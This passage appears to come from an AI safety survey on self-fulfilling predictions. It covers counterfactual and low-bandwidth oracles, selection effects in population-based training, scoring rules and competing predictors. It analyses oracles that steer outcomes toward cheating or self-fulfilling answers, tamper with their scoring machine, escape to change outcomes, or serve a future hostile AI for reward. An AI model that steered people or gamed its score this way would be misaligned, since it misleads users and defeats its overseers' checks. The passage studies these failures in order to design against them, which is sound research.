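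The high-bandwidth oracle differs from the low-bandwidth one only in its longer menu, which has 101 numbers spaced a tenth apart. The menu includes −2.5, which gives the lowest loss an honest oracle could get, but it also includes the cheating answer, 2.5. The oracle finds 2.5 during its trials and announces it from then on.

On one step in ten, chosen at random, the simulation hides the counterfactual oracle's answer and announces 0 instead. The oracle learns only from these steps, by averaging their outcomes. It soon settles at 1, the average outcome when the announcement is 0.

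| Design | Where it ends | Average loss there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deluded | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2, if people read the answer |

The counterfactual oracle's answer is not a fixed point either. Announcing 1 produces an average outcome of 2, so the loss on a published answer is 1 from the error plus 1 from the noise. The answer correctly predicts what would have happened if nobody had seen it.

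The designer of the simulation drew the curve by hand to produce each of these behaviours, so the percentages don't measure how often real oracles would go wrong. The deluded oracle is still a useful warning, because in most runs it ends up announcing a self-fulfilling prediction in the least predictable part of the range, even though it has no incentive to steer and doesn't represent its own influence.

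### Selection among models

Developers often train several models and keep the best. Even if each model's training uses a stop-gradient, the scores used to choose between finished models include the effects of their forecasts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests what such selection does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, as when a news recommender changes its readers' interests. An incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve the score. It is hidden if the learner would not learn to pursue it, whatever its capacity and however long it trained.

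They built two simple problems, which they called unit tests. In the supervised test, a model predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, and is trained on squared error. The best honest prediction is 0 for both. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. This manipulation adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss, so it lowers the total loss if that variance is above 0.25.

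The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained their agents myopically, so the agents should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it gives up reward now for reward later.

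Models trained by ordinary methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every few steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often failed, because a learner that has settled into defecting scores −0.5 at the moment of comparison and a settled cooperator scores 0. Selection therefore copies the cooperators, even though each learner's own training pushes it towards defection. Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with shorter gaps between rounds of selection.

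Krueger and colleagues expected selection to work by rewarding results over a longer period, but the agents failed even when selection followed every step. They proposed that agents could also learn to cooperate through correlation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation goes along with good rewards even though it does not cause the current one. To test this, they ran an agent without selection, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action. The agent gave no weight to future reward and acted at random a tenth of the time. It still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and some of these failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The result depended on a particular starting memory and a cooperative first state, without which the agent always learned to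 defect. The result still shows that ignoring future reward does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so a learner that makes its environment easier raises the next learner's score instead of its own. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training and stopped every Q-learning failure. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

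Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which 20 recommenders predicted which of ten types of article each of ten types of user would click. Showing users an article made their type more interested in similar articles and changed how often they came back. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training led to less drift than ordinary training. Context swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it was a poor fit because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another.

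The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. All of these environments are tiny, and the work predates today's large language models. The same reasoning still applies to any procedure that ranks predictors by their accuracy on events they influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a developer who chooses training settings by total score, which would favour settings that get round the stop-gradient. Such selection pushes towards the score-maximising report, but only to the extent that the candidates differ and the comparison includes the consequences of their reports.

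### Predictors that search

A stop-gradient limits how developers correct a model, but not what the finished model computes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a predictor could come to steer even if no gradient passed through the effects of its predictions. One is that the model compares possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either because developers built it to do so or because it learned to. Such a model would directly choose the score-maximising report, like the high-bandwidth oracle.

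Hudson adds that this could happen even if all the training data were historical. On such data, a model that reports what the evidence supports gives the same answers as one that reports whatever will score best, because no answer can change the past. Both models get the same loss, so the loss does not favour the honest one. They would differ only after deployment, once a prediction could affect its own outcome. How likely training is to produce the second kind of model depends on how it generalises, which neither Hudson's argument nor the toy experiments establish.

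Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* raised the issue through an informal story about a prediction machine. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer to a question is not really separate from the observation it expects. The probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, is then the probability of an event given itself, which must be one. If the machine reasons like this, any self-fulfilling prediction looks correct to the machine.

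John_Maxwell replied that a predictor need not treat itself as a cause. A machine-learning system that finds data about itself in its training set looks for patterns in it as it would in any other data. If it tries to predict the next output of the Predict-O-Matic in its world model, it has to simulate a machine simulating a machine, and so on, until it stops or falls back on a rough model. The predictor also cannot use its own answer as evidence before producing it.

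Maxwell uses the example of a stock analyst to show that steering takes extra work. The analyst believes a share is overvalued and plans to say so in a column, but realises that the column would make investors sell, so the share would no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. A system that only maps data to predictions does not do this search by default.

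Commenters on the post raised several objections. Evan Hubinger argued that training favours simple models. A predictor that knows enough to model itself would hold the same information in both its prediction machinery and its model of the world, and sharing one copy would be simpler. Maxwell answered that the machinery is not part of the data the system is trying to describe, and compared the idea to expecting a compression program to shrink its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that the simplicity of the model matters, not that of the data, and that in a network such as GPT-2 nearly all of the prediction machinery is learned, but the two did not reach agreement. Hubinger's argument applies only to a predictor that already has a detailed model of itself, which a weather model does not need.

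Lukas Finnveden raised a more tractable disagreement, about how the model is trained. He accepted that a model trained on fixed past data and then frozen would probably behave as Maxwell described. But if developers let the model predict the future and correct it once the future arrives, a model that finds self-fulfilling answers will score better than one that does not. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which was not the design they were discussing. Finnveden conceded that ordinary gradient descent treats the data as constant, but he expected an algorithm that tried things until something worked to end up looking for fixed points. The stop-gradient results support Maxwell on the narrow issue, since ordinary gradient updates do not reward a search for convenient outcomes. They also support Finnveden's warning that developers may believe they are doing supervised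 learning when they no longer are.

A predictor can also reach a self-fulfilling prophecy without any self-model, as Vanessa Kosoy showed in another comment. On each round the predictor announces A or B. After it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and after it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that the outcomes have fixed frequencies that it cannot affect, and it announces each at random with its currently estimated probability. If it announces B in a fraction b of rounds, B happens in a fraction b + 0.01(1 − b), which is larger than b unless b is already 1. The estimate for B therefore slowly rises until the predictor always announces B. This drift does not generally favour predictable outcomes. If B also failed 1% of the time after being announced, the estimate would settle at an even mixture of A and B, the least predictable mixture of two outcomes.

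Another commenter, Bunthut, questioned whether a rough self-model is any protection. Suppose the predictor believes only that "the box on the desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century, which depends on how carefully they protect the records, and so on what the box tells them. The predictor works out that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since people with insecure records buy more paper. That number will be accurate once announced, so the predictor gives it as an honest forecast. Its crude belief about itself becomes true because it acts on the belief. The example assumes that the predictor holds this odd belief, and nothing in the scoring explains why it would.

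Demski replied that John_Maxwell had drawn too sharp a line between searching for fixed points and arriving at them. A system that searches has to pick one prophecy from several, if only at random, so its choice becomes a way to influence the world. A system that doesn't search still has to answer, and may drift into a self-fulfilling pattern or keep contradicting itself. Demski imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. The predictions that work best as suggestions make the person's behaviour more regular, and later predictions pick up that regularity. Together, these effects unintentionally optimise the person's behaviour. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it will jump ahead to where the process is going, and some of the search for a fixed point will then happen inside the predictor.

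## How a counterfactual oracle works and where it fails

A predictor can gain from steering only if its score depends on events that its answer influenced. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle breaks that link, because it earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. One round of their design runs as follows:

1. Someone asks a question that events will settle by a fixed date, such as whether a town's petrol stations will run dry this week.
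2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. A random device hides the answer with a small probability ε (epsilon). This is an erasure event.
4. After an erasure, no person sees the answer. At the end of the week an automatic system compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. Without an erasure, people read the answer and act on it as they like. The oracle's reward is then zero, whatever happens.

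Each round is a separate episode, so the oracle earns nothing in one round by making the next question easier.

### Why the best answer is the unread forecast

Write o for the oracle's answer, F for the quantity it forecasts, and S(F, o) for its score under a proper scoring rule. The average reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0,

where E[… | erasure] is the average over occasions when the device hides the answer. On those occasions o cannot affect F, so the condition that makes a scoring rule proper holds, and the best answer is the average of F given an erasure. For a yes-or-no event scored by the Brier loss, the average reward is

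−ε[q(1 − q) + (o − q)²],

where q is the chance of the event when nobody reads the answer. It is highest at o = q. Since ε multiplies the whole expression, a tiny chance of erasure gives the same best answer as a large one.

This argument fails if the answer can influence the device. Under the Brier loss, a scored answer earns less than zero on average, so an oracle would gain by making erasure less likely if it could. The argument also fails if the oracle knows what the device will do. If the oracle knew that people would read its answer, every answer would earn zero and the oracle would have no reason to prefer an accurate one.

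In the petrol example, a forecast p leads to a shortage with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Suppose the chance without any forecast is 0.3, which is higher than f(0) = 0.2 because a forecast of zero calms drivers.

| Answer | Chance of a shortage if people read it | Average loss if hidden | Average loss if read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

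An oracle scored on published answers would choose 0, which is false. The counterfactual oracle chooses 0.3. When people read that, some fill up early and the chance of a shortage rises to 0.35, so the published answer is too low by 0.05. The forecast still influences drivers, but this does not improve the oracle's score.

### The cost of scoring few answers

If the device hides one answer in 100, the operators lose only 1% of the answers, but the oracle learns from just that 1%. Suppose it answers one question a day and estimates the chance of a shortage by counting how often one follows an erasure. After 100 scored answers, which take 10,000 days (27 years) to collect, its typical error is about 4.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect of publishing the forecast. Cutting the error to one point takes about 2,100 scores, or 210,000 questions. Hiding every second answer would make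 learning fifty times faster, but the operators would lose half the answers.

Developers can train the oracle on historical data first, then use erasures to keep it up to date. This pre-training shortens the early period in which the oracle's answers are close to random and people read nearly all of them. One of those answers could by chance be a harmful message, though random text is very unlikely to persuade anyone. Developers can also skip the training step whenever people read the answer. Otherwise, the learner treats the zero reward for each of those answers as a real score and has to pick out one informative reward from 99 empty ones.

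### Questions that have a useful unread answer

A counterfactual oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody read them, so its operators have to choose questions whose answers are still useful. Armstrong offered prizes for such questions in *Contest* (2019). His own example was a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder can't ask which project will do best, because after an erasure nobody would have funded it. The funder therefore commits that, if the device erases the answer, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle can then forecast which team would most consistently beat a random rival. The funder has to honor the commitment, so each erasure means funding two randomly chosen teams for a year.

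Armstrong reported in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) that the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. He found Wei Dai's the most useful. One of Dai's entries asked the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period, assuming that nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was erased, a program would measure how closely the predicted posts resembled the real ones. Otherwise, readers would get research early, and it would resemble what people would have written anyway.

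Dai also noticed a problem with using the oracle to predict news so that people can prepare for disasters. The oracle can never receive a score for a disaster severe enough to destroy its scoring system. Its forecasts therefore leave out such disasters, and people who rely on the forecasts may feel safer than they are.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design lets people read every answer and scores the oracle on what happens next, but it allows only answers from a short list. A choice from a million options carries about 20 bits of information, roughly as much as four random letters, which is too little to convey a persuasive argument or a working computer program.

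The funder can use this oracle more directly by having it name a team. The funder then supports that team and another chosen at random, and the oracle earns a reward if judges prefer its choice a year later. Dai suggested a version that finds software bugs. The oracle names a place in the code and a type of bug, experts look there, and the reward depends on how serious the bug is.

Limiting the oracle to a list of answers does not remove its incentive to steer. If it could choose only from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on for the petrol stations, it would still choose 0%, because that forecast has the lowest loss once drivers have read it. Safety therefore depends on every item on the list being harmless, whatever the reason for choosing it. A commenter on the contest gave a case where this condition fails. People ask for the best of several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI that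 is about to emerge. If the hostile AI would later give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle does best by recommending a different one.

Splitting a long answer into short ones has a similar weakness. Two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message if people can't check the first half before they receive the second. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that people can break into parts whose answers they can verify one at a time.

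### The same design in other terms

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in machine-learning terms. An erasure means that the operators have picked the current question as a training example. The correct answer then comes from the world, without any influence from the oracle. Training continues for as long as people use the system. When an answer is not erased, people use it and the oracle does not learn from it.

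The random choice is the main difference from ordinary practice, in which developers train a model on old data and then release it. Old data become outdated and contain coincidences that don't last. Dai credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the argument for choosing at random. If the learner can't predict which questions will become training examples, those questions can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on them should extend to the others.

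The argument applies to the questions but not always to the outcomes. In the petrol example, shortages follow 30% of hidden forecasts and 35% of published ones, no matter how random the device is. The problem doesn't arise in Christiano's own application, where a system predicts what a human would have told it to do if anyone had asked, because the correct answer there is already counterfactual.

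Armstrong worked out a version that needs no reward. The oracle receives a history h of past observations and predictions, with a special symbol e wherever an erasure took place. Before each prediction it adds an e to the history, as though an erasure had just happened, and then forecasts the next observation in the usual way. If the hidden prediction doesn't leak, then for any two predictions p and p′

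P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′).

The forecast no longer depends on itself, so there is no fixed point to search for. The operators can also compare the forecasts with and without the extra e to see how much publication matters. For the petrol stations, the forecast is 0.3 with e and 0.4, the fixed point, without it. Hubinger and colleagues later considered a related step for language models, conditioning a model on nobody using its output.

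Causal influence diagrams give another way to check the design. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark an agent's decision and its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves that an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has both the incentive and the ability to steer the world. An erasure cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, which removes the ability. When the answer is published, the reward is always zero, which cuts the arrows into the reward and removes the incentive.

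*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents both cases in one diagram, called a twin network, which contains two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual copy, but the reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer.

A diagram can't rule out incentives that depend on missing arrows, such as one from the answer to the machine that computes the score. The test also assumes a perfectly rational agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only the effects of its choice. An agent that treated its choice as evidence about what similar agents do could have incentives that the diagram doesn't show.

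*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures from the real world into the oracle's model. The oracle learns a model of how the world works from everything it observes, then builds an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen. It picks the answer that best predicts events in the altered copy and shows that answer to real people, and operators never have to hide anything.

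The learning system then has to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having seen them face one. In the petrol example, an oracle that has seen many published forecasts can learn the line f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, but it cannot work out from that line what happens when no forecast is published. Extending the line to a forecast of zero gives 0.2, whereas silence leads to 0.3. Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rorke's random erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data. He also suggests using records of times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since such an answer gives them no more information about petrol than a blank screen would.

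### Several oracles

Hiding one forecast doesn't produce an uninfluenced world if another forecast is still public. Suppose that two rival firms each run a counterfactual oracle for the same town, with separate random devices that each hide one forecast in 100. When one firm's forecast is hidden, drivers can nearly always read the other's. If both oracles announce p, and drivers react to two identical forecasts as they would to one, each oracle will see shortages with probability

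0.99(0.2 + 0.5p) + 0.01 × 0.3.

This equals p only at about 0.398, so the two oracles end up almost exactly at the fixed point of 0.4, even though neither has ever learned from an outcome that its own forecast influenced. In the bank example, where any forecast of 0.5 or more makes failure 95% likely, two oracles that both started near 0.95 would stay near it.

A commenter on Dai's post raised this problem and noted that it disappears if all the oracles use the same random device in the same way, which is easy to arrange within one firm but hard among competitors. Holtman repeats a related warning from Armstrong and O'Rorke that an oracle's answers become harder to interpret if people who face a blank screen routinely consult a second oracle.

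The same difficulty arises if people use one oracle to check another. In an entry to *Contest*, Evan Hubinger proposed that after an erasure a person should answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions. The oracle's reward would depend on how closely its hidden answer matched the person's. Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the final answer easier to predict. Christiano thought it would have no incentive to do so if it optimized only for the question it was answering.

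Hubinger considered giving a reward only when the device had hidden the answers to all the smaller questions too. With a 1% chance of erasure and three smaller questions, this would happen once in 100 million attempts. Dai also pointed out that the person would then have to do all the work unaided, so the oracle would be predicting the result of a task nobody had the resources to finish.

### Messages from the erased world

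An oracle that predicts long texts can pass on harmful ones without having harmful aims. One contest entry proposed that operators ask for the most useful message they would send back to themselves after a week in which the oracle stayed silent. The message might contain lottery numbers, research papers or the location of a disaster. Its author then noticed that if a hostile AI took control during the silent week, that AI would write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people in the world where the AI had not yet appeared. If each message could also quote a message from further ahead, people could receive such texts from decades in the future.

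Dai replied that this requires an unusual kind of hostile AI, one that would spend effort in its own world to help a counterpart in a world where the erasure never took place. A forecaster that accepts this reply is relying on a guess about how a hostile AI would reason, which seems a weak basis for a safety argument.

The entry's author first suggested using only short-range oracles whose forecasts never overlap, though this would need worldwide coordination. He later accepted a less demanding rule: after the erasure of an answer that looks N days ahead, the operators stop using such oracles for N days and live on insurance money in the meantime. This breaks the relay, because nobody can quote a second message during the silent period. A hostile AI that emerges within a single period could still get a message through, so the author thought people should not use any oracle that can give long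 answers. Dai considered this too categorical.

Rare erasures also give great influence to anyone who controls what happens after them. One remaining problem Dai lists is an oracle that expects a hostile government or a misaligned AI to take over its training data. The oracle's best answer is then whatever that government or AI would reward, and it would give this answer whenever there is no erasure and people read it.

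### Does training produce the intended oracle?

The reward formula describes what an ideal oracle would do, but training might produce a different oracle. A capable model that was never rewarded for a self-fulfilling answer could still work out how drivers react, and might announce the fixed point of 0.4 because that answer will be true once people read it.

Erasures do provide some protection here. The model has to answer before the device acts, so it also answers 0.4 on the occasions when its answer is hidden, and shortages then happen only 30% of the time. On those occasions its average loss is 0.01 higher than if it had answered 0.3, and training corrects it. Historical data can't correct it because, as Hudson argued, both kinds of model have the same loss on events that no answer could have changed.

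These corrections are rare. If publication affects the outcome of one question in 50, and the device hides one answer in 100, only one question in 5,000 produces a correction. The corrections stop altogether if the model can tell which answers the device will hide, for instance because the operators never let the device hide the answer to an urgent question.

Alex Turner objected to Dai's post on different grounds. He argued that because the score comes from a physical machine, a capable oracle might tamper with it, and that making the machine hard to attack amounts to confining a system that is looking for ways to cause harm. Dai answered that the machine could be very simple, since it would only have to store the answer and measure its distance from the correct one. Another commenter replied to Turner that gradient descent would not favour tampering, so the risk lay in what kind of model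 training happened to produce.

Dai came to agree that this was the harder problem. A model that tries to reduce its true error and a model that tries to reduce the number the machine computes behave identically until one of them finds a way to tamper. Even the first model could reduce its error by escaping and changing the outcome. Dai concluded that developers need a model that predicts as though it had no influence on the outcome, even when it has some. Dai called this kind of model, a consequence-blind predictor, "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

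Hubinger suggested that models that care about later episodes may be simpler, so training may find them even though nothing rewards that concern. Dai doubted this because a model that sacrifices accuracy now for accuracy later has a higher loss now, so gradient descent should keep reducing its concern for the future. Hubinger pointed out that today's reinforcement learning relies on a strict boundary at the end of each episode, and that a model acting in the real world may continue to plan past it. Dai answered that an oracle giving a single answer has no later steps to plan for. That reply is convincing for a simple forecaster but less so for a model that developers first trained on long tasks and then adapted to answer questions.

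Christiano questioned whether erasures are necessary at all. In the *Contest* discussion he said that developers usually collect data while various models are in use, then choose the settings that would have predicted those data best. Each candidate is scored on outcomes that other models' answers influenced, so it gains nothing from its own influence. He accepted that this procedure converges to a fixed point and asked why that would be bad. The bank example suggests an answer, since retraining from a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.95 and the bank fails. Erasures prevent drift towards a bad fixed point, but Christiano's point still limits what they add, because ordinary training already avoids deliberately searching for one.

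### The answer describes another world

Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle gives its readers a forecast for a world in which they didn't read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that such an answer "describes the wrong world". People who ask a question know that they will read the answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the forecast doesn't describe their situation. Heitzig directs this criticism at proposals from Bengio and colleagues, whose Scientist AI programme also uses counterfactual questions.

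In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. The chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle would announce 40%. But Heitzig's formula for how she and her investors react gives a chance of about 31% after that announcement. A founder who planned on 40% would be nine points too optimistic, because the announcement itself lowered her chance.

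Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult an oracle to be informed. He objects to letting the oracle choose among several self-fulfilling answers, and proposes that it report a set of values fixed by a rule. A counterfactual oracle already avoids that choice, but its forecast may be wrong once people have read it.

How serious this is depends on the question. In the bank example, a forecast below 0.5 leaves the chance of failure at 0.2. If the chance is also 0.2 when nobody reads a forecast, the counterfactual answer is still correct once published, and it avoids the panic that a forecast of 0.95 would cause. For warnings, like the flood forecast that leads a town to build a barrier, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is usually more useful. Holtman likewise argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. But a driver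 who wants to know whether there will be petrol on Friday, after everyone has seen the forecast, needs the figure of 35%.

Operators could narrow the gap by publishing a fixed forecast, say 40%, after each erasure instead of showing a blank screen. If shortages follow that forecast 40% of the time, the oracle learns to answer 40%, and its answer is still right when people read it. The oracle has no incentive to steer, because its own answer never affects an outcome it is scored on. But the operators now have to choose the substitute forecast. If they publish 20% for the bank, the oracle will learn to answer 20%, and if they publish 95%, it will learn to answer 95%. Both answers are correct, so the operators would be deciding whether the bank survives.

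## Changing the scoring rule or the form of the answer

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer events because its operators hide the answers that count towards its score. Three other proposals let people read every answer. Oesterheld and colleagues look for a better way to score forecasts, Hudson makes predictors compete with one another, and Heitzig has the oracle report a set of numbers instead of one.

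### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

The Brier loss rewards steering, and so does every other strictly proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues begin with a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. For a yes-or-no event, every proper score has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where p is the forecast, q is the true probability, G is a function whose graph curves upward, and g is the slope of G. An honest forecaster has p = q, so the last term vanishes and the average score is G(q). Since G is curved, honest forecasts of some probabilities score higher than honest forecasts of others. A forecaster without influence has to accept whatever q happens to be, but one with influence gains by pushing q towards values where G is higher.

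The earlier result about the slope of the Brier loss at a fixed point therefore extends to other smooth proper scores. The slope is now g(p) × f′(p), where f is the reaction function, and a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best-scoring forecast only if one of those factors is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for a function f drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions.

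Steering can raise a forecaster's score even if there is only one fixed point and people's reactions dampen every change in the forecast. The proof starts with a public that believes the forecaster completely, so that every forecast comes true. Some forecast p′ then scores higher than a given fixed point p\*. The next step is to make the public slightly less trusting, so that only p\* is exactly right. The forecast p′ is now a little wrong, but if the loss of trust is small enough, the error lowers its score by less than its original lead over p\*.

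The same theory limits how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be:

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p).

Here g(p) reflects how much the forecaster gains by shifting the event's probability, and g′(p) reflects how steeply the penalty rises with error. For the Brier loss, the ratio |g|/g′ is the forecast's distance from one half. If raising the forecast by one point changes the event's probability by at most L points, the best-scoring forecast's error is at most L/2. In the petrol example L is 0.5, so the error can be at most 0.25, or 25 points. The best-scoring forecast there is 0%, which is 20 points too low.

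Cross-entropy, the loss that developers use for language models, has a smaller ratio, at most about 0.22. For the petrol stations, the best-scoring forecast under this loss is 17.6%, which leads to a 28.8% chance of a shortage. This 11-point error is the largest possible under cross-entropy when L is 0.5. It is about half the error under the Brier loss, but still large enough to matter to a driver.

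Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the forecast with the best quadratic score for 948 of them. The other runs took too long. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Errors tended to be larger when people reacted more strongly (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from an even split between the outcomes (a correlation of 0.41). The simulation shows that sizeable errors don't require a contrived example, but not how common they would be in practice, because random functions need not resemble how real people react.

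### An exponential score for yes-or-no events

Given this bound, developers can limit the error by choosing a rule whose ratio |g|/g′ is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, up to a constant factor. Its first derivative is e^(Kp) and its second is K e^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K at every forecast. The error is then at most L/K, which developers can make as small as they like by increasing K. They need to know only an upper limit on how strongly people react, not the reaction function itself.

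With K = 50, the best forecast for the petrol stations is 42%, which leads to a 41% chance of a shortage. The fixed point is 40%.

The drawback is that the stakes are severely imbalanced. Overstating a probability by a given amount is penalized e^(K/6) times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half, a factor of more than 4,000 for K = 50. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could realistically pay a human forecaster on such a scale, and that a model trained this way might learn to predict well near two-thirds and badly near one half. They also prove that any proper rule that guarantees small errors has such an imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

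The rule also still scores some fixed points higher than others. Since G is convex, the best-scoring fixed point under any strictly proper rule is always the highest or the lowest, and under the exponential rule it is the highest. The bank-run example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under a rule that keeps errors within one point, the best-scoring forecast is about 91%, while under the mirrored rule, which replaces p with 1 − p, it is just under 10%. Both forecasts are almost exactly right once published, so the developer's choice of formula may determine whether the bank survives, even if the developer thinks of it as a technical detail.

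With three or more outcomes, the guarantee no longer holds. A forecast is a point in a triangle, or in a higher-dimensional shape if there are more than three outcomes, and honest forecasts along a contour line of G all have the same expected score. Every strictly proper rule has some stretch of contour along which an error lowers the expected score very little. If people react to that error by making the outcome easier to score well on, misreporting raises the expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, whatever the rule, the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to L when L is small. The constant in their proof is only about 0.013, so the theorem rules out arbitrarily small errors but not a rule with tolerable errors.

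### Minimising regret

Another option is to keep an ordinary scoring rule and change what counts as the best forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues measure regret by scoring rival forecasts on the outcomes that follow the forecaster's own announcements. Under the Brier loss, the regret for announcing p is (p − f(p))², which is zero only when p is a fixed point of f. They prove that a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero exactly when its average error does.

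They describe the idea as a game in which one player picks a forecast p to match a distribution q, and the other picks q to match f(p). The game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, which happens only if p is a fixed point of f and q equals p. Both players may score higher at one fixed point than at another, but neither can reach the better one alone. Prediction markets behave similarly if each trader can hardly move the market's forecast, because such a trader has little to gain from using the forecast to steer the outcome. The market's equilibrium forecast is then close to a fixed point.

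This approach works for any number of outcomes, but which fixed point it reaches depends on chance, for instance on where training started. Oesterheld and colleagues think that is safer than having an optimiser choose, and they suggest using such a predictor only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. Operators can follow that advice only if they know a good deal about how people will react.

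### Predictors that compete

Hudson changes the question as well as the scoring rule. A forecast affects the outcome through what people do in response, so a user can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that has to give one number scores best by predicting exactly 70%, which means the patient gets no extra care and the average Brier loss is 0.13. Any higher forecast triggers the extra care and raises the average loss to at least 0.41.

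Asking for two numbers removes that trick but allows another. The honest predictions are that 90% of patients would die without extra care and 20% with it. Given these, the unit provides the care and the loss is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports that 95% would die with extra care, the unit withholds it, 90% die and the loss is 0.09. Nobody can check the false number, because no patient receives the extra care.

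Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a user consults a single predictor and takes whichever action looks best, no symmetric scoring rule makes honesty optimal in every case. A symmetric rule treats all actions and outcomes alike, so developers don't have to write the user's values into the score.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and to score each one relative to the others. With two predictors and the Brier loss, the first one's average score is

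[q(1 − q) + (p₂ − q)²] − [q(1 − q) + (p₁ − q)²] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

where q is the true probability given the action the user takes. The unpredictability term q(1 − q) cancels. That term was the whole reason to prefer the action that left most patients dead, so a predictor no longer gains from making the outcome more certain. With more than two predictors, each one's score is its own result minus the average of the others'.

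The user also has to commit to a decision rule. For each action, the user considers only the most favourable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best. Two cases show why false forecasts don't last:

- Suppose both predictors claim that 95% would die with extra care. Both score zero. If one of them switches to the honest 20%, the user believes it and provides the care, and the switcher scores 0.75² = 0.5625 because its rival was 75 points out.
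- Suppose both claim that only 10% would die without extra care. If one switches to the honest 90%, the user still acts on the other's rosy forecast, so the decision stays the same and the switcher scores 0.8² = 0.64.

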